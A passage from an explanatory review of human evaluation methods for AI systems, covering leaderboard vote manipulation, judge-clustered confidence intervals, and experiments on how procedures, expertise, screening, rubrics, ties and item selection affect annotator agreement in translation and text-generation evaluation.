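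Careless voting distorts a ranking less than deliberate manipulation does. Suppose A leads B by 400 votes out of 10,000. Replacing a random 10% of the votes with coin flips would reduce the expected lead to 360, well above its standard error of 100. But adding 401 votes from people who want B to win would put B ahead. Random votes can still change the order of systems that are closer together. Huang and colleagues describe a case study by Zhao and colleagues in which making 10% of votes random moved two models by up to five ranks. They also cite Min and colleagues, who found that a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million could substantially change the top of the Arena ranking.

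### Confidence intervals that group the votes

Most leaderboards publish confidence intervals, but these often leave out the uncertainty from the choice of judges. A common method is to resample the votes at random, as if each came from a different person. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, did this with 2,696 votes from seven people. It has about 180 votes for each pair of systems, which would give a win rate a standard error of 3.7 points if the votes were independent. If the judges' leans toward one system or the other had a standard deviation of 10 points, the true standard error would be about 5.3 points.

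Other studies resample items or votes. *Video2World* (2026) collected 243 judgments of interactive 3D worlds, three for each comparison, from 12 raters. It resampled the source videos and states that the resulting intervals apply to this group of raters. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French chatbot arena, resampled individual votes and notes that this can't account for people who voted more than once.

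*CoArena* instead publishes intervals that group votes by judge. To find the variance of a simple win rate, the analyst subtracts the overall win rate from each vote (1 for A, 0 for B) and adds up the differences for each judge. The analyst then squares each judge's sum, adds the squares together and divides by the squared number of votes. A judge's differences mostly cancel out before the squaring if they are due to chance, but accumulate if the judge consistently favours one system.

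Suppose ten judges cast 100 votes each. Five of them choose A 70 times and five choose A 46 times, for an overall win rate of 58%, which is 8 points above an even split. If all 1,000 votes were independent, the standard error would be 1.6 points and the lead would be clearly significant. But votes from the same judge are correlated, so the standard error has to be calculated from the differences between judges. Each judge is 12 votes above or below the average of 58, so the squared differences add up to 10 × 144 = 1,440. Dividing by 1,000² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.8 points, or 4.0 after the usual correction for a small number of judges. The lead is then two standard errors. With ten judges it would have to be about 2.3 to be significant at the 5% level, so we can't rule out that people in general have no preference.

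When several people judge the same prompts, the votes on each prompt are also related. An analyst can account for both relationships by adding the variance calculated with votes grouped by judge to the variance calculated with votes grouped by prompt, then subtracting the ordinary variance, which the sum counts twice.

Resampling judges instead of items can change which preferences are distinguishable from a tie. For the 18 story comparisons in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, ten of the 95% intervals excluded a tie when the researchers resampled only the story pairs, but only five did when they resampled the judges instead. In 12 of the 18 comparisons, votes varied more between judges than between story pairs.

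Grouping by judge works poorly with very few judges, because they give only a rough estimate of the variance between judges. With three judges, as in the emoji audit, the formula would use only three sums and could give an interval that is much too narrow or much too wide. Large public leaderboards have plenty of voters, but outsiders can check their intervals only if the published data include an anonymous code for each voter.

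## Controlled comparisons: which procedures raise agreement

To test whether a procedure raises agreement, researchers need to collect judgments of the same outputs under different procedures, preferably from the same people. They need to check the quality of the ranking as well as kappa, because either can improve without the other.

### Translations judged singly or side by side

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, asked professional translators to judge news translations using three procedures. In the first, translators saw one translation at a time and marked its errors using MQM, the method in Riley and colleagues' study. In the second, they marked errors the same way but saw two translations side by side. In the third, they saw two translations and, without marking errors, said whether one was better or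 much better than the other, or the two were about the same.

The same three translators judged each text under all three procedures. For each language pair, the researchers made the comparisons hard by choosing five pairs of systems that an automatic metric couldn't reliably tell apart. They converted each translator's scores into a win for one system or a tie, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha.

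| | Errors marked, one translation | Errors marked, side by side | Choice only, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Alpha, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| System pairs with a significant difference | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Of the four gains in alpha over marking one translation at a time, only one is large, from 0.23 to 0.36. The others are 0.03 or less, and each alpha has a standard error of at least 0.02, so they could easily be due to chance. The Chinese–English figures also exclude one translator who marked far more errors than the rest, and this exclusion reduced the data from 377 text segments to 220.

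The procedures put nine of the ten pairs of systems in the same order. The exception was the English–German pair Online-A and Online-Y. Online-A led under both kinds of error marking, but Online-Y led by a non-significant margin (p = 0.26) when translators chose between the two translations without marking errors. They called 37% of the segments ties when choosing this way, compared with 17% when they marked errors in one translation at a time. Song and colleagues think the choice scale is too coarse to detect small differences.

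Higher agreement did not help separate the systems. Side-by-side error marking had the highest alpha for English–German but yielded a significant difference in only two of the five pairs, compared with three for each other procedure. All these tests treat the translators as fixed, so the nearly identical rankings are not evidence that new translators would agree.

Side-by-side display made translators more consistent in marking errors that two translations shared, which is the best evidence that it improves the measurement. Marking a shared error in only one translation creates a false difference between their scores. The proportion of shared errors marked in both translations rose from 27% to 67% for Chinese–English and from 45% to 79% for English–German.

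About half of this gain may have another cause, because consistency also rose by 18 to 20 points for systems that translators never saw together. The researchers suggest that making comparisons sharpened the translators' standards in general. But they collected the single-translation marks in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so another year of experience or memory of the texts may also have helped.

The researchers estimate that choosing between translations without marking errors costs about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time, which makes it good value for ranking systems. The choice of procedure matters much more for labelling individual segments, because any two procedures produced the same result on only 55% to 64% of segment comparisons.

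### Two scores or one choice

Many developers collect choices between chatbot replies because they expect people to choose more reliably than they score. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this on 720 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic data set. Graduate students scored each reply from 1 to 5. At a different time, the same students saw the replies in pairs and chose the better one or neither. Two students judged each pair.

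Preferences inferred from the scores matched 54% of the time, and direct choices 59%. Weighted kappa, which treats two opposite choices as a larger disagreement than a choice and a tie, was 0.38 for the scores and 0.40 for the choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that choices give better data. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, which compared image ratings, found a somewhat larger advantage for choices.

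A student's direct choice matched the preference implied by the same student's scores only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students' choices matched. The researchers infer that scores and choices measure partly different things. Ordinary inconsistency could also explain much of the mismatch, since people who repeated an identical comparison in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave the same answer only 68% of the time. Testing these two explanations would require students to repeat one of the tasks.

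Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that the pairs judges disagreed on most were mostly different in the two formats. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the item. That conclusion is too strong with only two judges per item. Two people will often agree by chance on an item that divides the population evenly, so the same item can easily show strong disagreement in one format and not in the other.

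### Experts overturn a ranking

The choice of judges can matter more than the rating method. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated ten sets of translations per language pair from the 2020 WMT competition, including two or three sets by human translators. Six professional translators marked errors in all ten sets. Another six professionals and a group of crowd workers scored the same translations from 0 to 6.

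The published averages show how often each evaluation put two sets of translations in the same order as the professionals who marked errors.

| Evaluation | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT scores | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd, 0 to 6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

For Chinese–English, the original ranking matched the experts' order no more often than a random ranking would. The two professional groups agreed almost perfectly about the systems even though one marked errors in detail and the other gave a single score. Professionals and the crowd differed far more when using the same scale, but part of that gap may be because each segment received three professional ratings and only one crowd rating.

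Both professional groups ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The original Chinese–English judges, crowdworkers who compared each output with a reference translation, had ranked one human translation last of nine. The second group of crowdworkers ranked the same translation seventh of ten, behind five machine systems. A ranking error can therefore persist when new judges come from the same kind of population.

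Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because those are easier to check. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites a similar finding that crowdworkers tend to judge a text more by its form than by its content.

The two professional groups' scores for individual segments correlated at only about 0.5. Freitag and colleagues expected detailed error marking to become necessary as systems grew closer in quality. The later side-by-side experiment gives this prediction little support, since translators who only chose between translations told apart at least as many systems of similar quality as those who marked errors.

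#### What translation evaluation does now

Translation researchers have nevertheless kept error marking. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes MQM and Error Span Annotation (ESA) as the de facto standards at WMT. In ESA, annotators mark errors without categorizing them and then give the translation a score from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional annotators used ESA for all but two language pairs.

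WMT (2026) planned "contrastive" human evaluation for 2026, in which annotators judge several translations of a text together, as in *Contrastive ESA* (2026). *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the resulting data contain 102,060 annotated items and 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems. Only 19% of segment-system combinations have more than one annotation. Most of the budget therefore goes to coverage, as Riley and colleagues' results support, but agreement can be measured only on the combinations with repeated annotations.

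Professional annotators still mark different errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared repeated human annotations of WMT data from 2023, and the overlap between marked passages was at most 0.51, where 1 is perfect overlap.

Some of this disagreement comes from overlooked errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, highly skilled translators using a more detailed procedure marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, while WMT's annotators had marked 21% of the errors the translators marked. This implies that the translators marked roughly four times as much, which would by itself raise the share of anyone else's marks that they matched. Some of their extra marks may not have been real errors.

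### Experts and general readers

Open-ended writing has no source text to check against, so expertise may matter in a different way. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had three people rate each story from 1 to 5. People wrote 200 of the short stories, and GPT-2, an early language model whose stories often made little sense, wrote the other 200. The table shows how much higher the human stories were rated on average.

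| | Crowd, rated separately | Crowd, rated side by side | English teachers, rated separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.02 to 0.27 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Likability | −0.05 to 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The first column gives ranges because new workers rated the human stories on each of three days. On some days, they saw hardly any difference between the human and GPT-2 stories. Showing the two stories side by side made the difference clear, but alpha was no higher than before, ranging from −0.04 to 0.20.

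The teachers' likability ratings are an even more extreme case, with an alpha of −0.01 for human stories and −0.07 for GPT-2 stories, although the teachers clearly liked the human stories more. The researchers calculated alpha separately for each type of story, so the difference in ratings between the two types could not raise it. Three other teachers, hired through a freelance site, also rated the human stories higher on coherence, relevance and likability. Teachers were also fairly cheap to hire. Rating 200 stories cost $144 with crowdworkers, $187.50 with the first teachers and $262.50 with the freelancers.

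Experts and other readers may want different things when the writing is better. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short literary passages by trained writers with passages by AI models such as GPT-4o, all imitating well-known authors. The judges were 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers.

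| | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, writing quality | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| AI win rate, writing quality | about 27% | about 57% |
| Kappa, closeness to the author's style | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| AI win rate, closeness to the author's style | about 29% | about 51% |

These win rates are converted from published odds ratios. The trained readers agreed much more, but replacing general readers with them would have reversed the result for writing quality. The general readers' preference for AI was highly significant even when the analysis grouped votes by reader, so the study could establish what they preferred despite their kappa of 0.08.

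Which panel is better depends on whose preferences the study is meant to represent. The trained readers had also written the human passages. None of them judged their own, but they may have favoured the style of writers with similar training. When Chakrabarty and colleagues trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI's writing (58% among trained readers and 70% among general readers).

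In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), laypeople and experts rated emotional-support replies on three qualities, labelled "soothe", "reframe" and "endorse". They differed less in what they valued than general and expert judges do on writing quality. Agreement between two experts was 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 respectively, while agreement between two laypeople was 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08. Averaged lay ratings agreed with averaged expert ratings at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41, so a larger lay panel might get closer to the experts on emotional support. On writing quality, a larger general panel would only measure its difference in taste from the experts more precisely.

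In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts rated conversations using the same criteria as crowdworkers. The experts sometimes disagreed for good reasons, and the researchers advise against treating expert labels as the truth.

### Training, tests and filters

Researchers who use crowdworkers can train and test them first. For *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022), Zhang, Mille and colleagues taught 200 crowdworkers to evaluate summaries, using definitions and worked examples, and then tested them against the researchers' own answers. Twenty-six workers passed with at most one mistake, and twelve of them also completed a longer task of about an hour.

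Eight of the twelve then rated how much information summaries shared with a reference summary. Their alpha was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for 276 workers who hadn't gone through the selection. This is one of the largest measured effects of any procedure on agreement. Recruiting the twelve cost $514, or about $43 each.

However, the selected workers' ratings correlated at only 0.03 with experts' ratings on a sample of 50 questions. The 95% interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the experiment can't show whether selection made the ratings more accurate. It also can't separate the effect of training from that of selection, because the researchers did not test training without selection.

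Filtering workers after the task was less efficient. Dropping those who read too fast or did fewer than three tasks hardly changed alpha. A statistical program that estimated each worker's reliability from the ratings raised alpha to 0.38. A stricter threshold raised it to 0.75, but left ratings for only 18 of the 30 tasks, with an average of 1.2 workers on each.

Chance can make simple rules for admitting crowdworkers seem to raise agreement. Karpinska and colleagues first accepted any crowdworker, then required a good record, at least 1,000 approved tasks and residence in an English-speaking country. Alpha rose from 0.02 to 0.14 for coherence and from 0.13 to 0.27 for relevance. When they repeated the study with the stricter rules on another day, alpha was −0.03 for coherence and 0.02 for relevance.

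Screening tests also change whose preferences a study measures. Zhang and colleagues kept 6% of the people who started. Screening that strictly is reasonable if the test catches people who don't read, or if its questions have factual answers. But if people have to pick the better of two good poems, the test selects those who share the researchers' taste.

Selecting judges by how often they agree with others has a similar effect. For *RAVEL* (2026), 36 writing experts scored texts written by language models, and the five who had agreed most with the rest then re-checked all the annotations intended for publication. This may catch mistakes, but it also gives the final decision to the people with the most typical opinions. It is safer to remove judges only for failing checks unrelated to taste, such as whether they followed an instruction hidden in the text.

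### More specific questions

Asking judges about one specific quality should remove some disagreement about what to prioritise, but its effect on agreement is inconsistent. In the study of literary passages, trained readers agreed more about style than overall quality when the AI worked from a prompt (0.58 against 0.41), but less about style when the AI was trained on the author's complete works (0.54 against 0.67). Lay judges' low agreement about emotional support also shows that naming a quality doesn't necessarily make it easy to judge. Hwang and colleagues' separate ratings for each criterion helped explain why experts and an automated judge disagreed, which is useful even if kappa doesn't rise.

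A detailed rubric lists what judges should look for and how much each item counts. The translation experiment comes closest to testing one, since the same people compared the same translations with and without marking errors. Error marking raised alpha from 0.24 to 0.36 for English–German but only from 0.24 to 0.25 for Chinese–English. The teachers who rated stories asked for a rubric, but the researchers did not test one.

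Discussion may reveal where a rubric is needed. Two of the teachers reviewed 60 of their strongest disagreements, leaving out likability. In about 20% of cases, one teacher corrected a simple mistake in a rating. Other disagreements came from unclear rules, such as whether slang that suits a story counts as bad grammar. After discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories, although another pair might have reached different answers.

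A narrow rubric can also raise agreement by excluding what people disagree about. Suppose 60% of users prefer the longer of two equally accurate answers and 40% prefer the shorter one. If the rubric tells judges to count only factual errors, they can all agree on a tie. The tie is correct for accuracy, but it leaves out most users' preference for the longer answer. Researchers who need both can ask judges for an overall choice before showing them the rubric.

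### Ties and strength of preference

None of these experiments gave the same judges the same pairs with and without a tie option, but the chatbot comparison allows an estimate of the option's effect. The students chose neither reply 20% of the time. Two students judging the same pair gave the same answer on 59% of pairs, chose opposite replies on 19%, and split between choosing a reply and choosing neither on 22%. Fleiss' kappa for these answers is about 0.36.

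If every "neither" had been a coin flip between the replies, raw agreement would have risen to about 66%, while kappa would have fallen to about 0.31. The win rate would also be noisier. For evenly matched systems, counting the ties as half a win gives the same precision with 20% fewer votes. This assumes that people who answer "neither" have no preference. If they lean slightly one way, a forced choice would record some of that preference, which is lost in a tie.

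In the same data, asking how strongly people prefer an output had a small effect on agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40 for the direction of the choice alone and 0.44 with strength included. Researchers who collect strength ratings also have to decide whether strong preferences should count for more. If 60 people slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B, A wins 60% of the votes. But B wins by 80 points to 60 if a slight preference counts as one point and a strong one as two, as in Song and colleagues' scoring.

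### Shorter texts and contrasting items

When people saw two translations side by side, they agreed more about short ones than long ones. With choices only, alpha was 0.30 for the shortest third of the Chinese–English segments and 0.21 for the longest third. For English–German, it was 0.31 and 0.16. There was no such pattern when translators marked errors in one translation at a time.

These segments differed in more than length, so splitting long outputs into pieces might not have the same effect. Splitting them would also hide problems that only appear across a whole text, such as a story that contradicts itself. WMT has moved the other way and now gives systems whole documents of several paragraphs.

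Song and colleagues found no clear relation between agreement and how similar two systems' wording was. With choices only, alpha for systems with less similar wording was higher for English–German (0.26 against 0.22) and slightly lower for Chinese–English (0.23 against 0.25). Outputs can differ in wording without differing in quality, so selecting items whose outputs look different may not raise agreement.

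Even when selection works, it exaggerates the gap between systems. Suppose systems A and B give almost identical answers to 80% of prompts, and people split evenly on those. On the other 20%, 70% of people prefer A's answer. Selecting only that 20% raises A's win rate from 54% to 70%. Kappa computed on "left or right" labels rises from 0.03 to 0.16. Kappa computed on "A or B" labels falls from 0.03 to 0, because the selected prompts do not differ from each other in how many people prefer A.

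This kind of selection is useful if researchers choose items before they see any votes and correct for the selection afterwards. To do so, they need to record what share of all prompts they selected. In this example the share is 20%, so if they treat the near-identical answers as ties, the 20-point margin becomes an overall margin of 4 points. A set of difficult prompts, such as MT-Bench or the harder texts that WMT chose for 2025, can also be a sensible test, but its win rate applies only to those prompts, not everyday use.

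Dropping items because the judges disagreed on them is much harder to justify, since it raises agreement even among random votes. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the pairs with the strongest disagreement, weighted kappa for direct choices rose from 0.40 to 0.64. But random answers with the same overall frequencies would have reached almost 0.4 after the same filter.

Deliberately choosing contested items can make judges look less reliable. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowdworkers labelled texts from 14 published papers and agreed with the original coders at an average alpha of 0.199. The researchers had oversampled texts that were hard to agree on, and they note that this made agreement lower than in the full collection.
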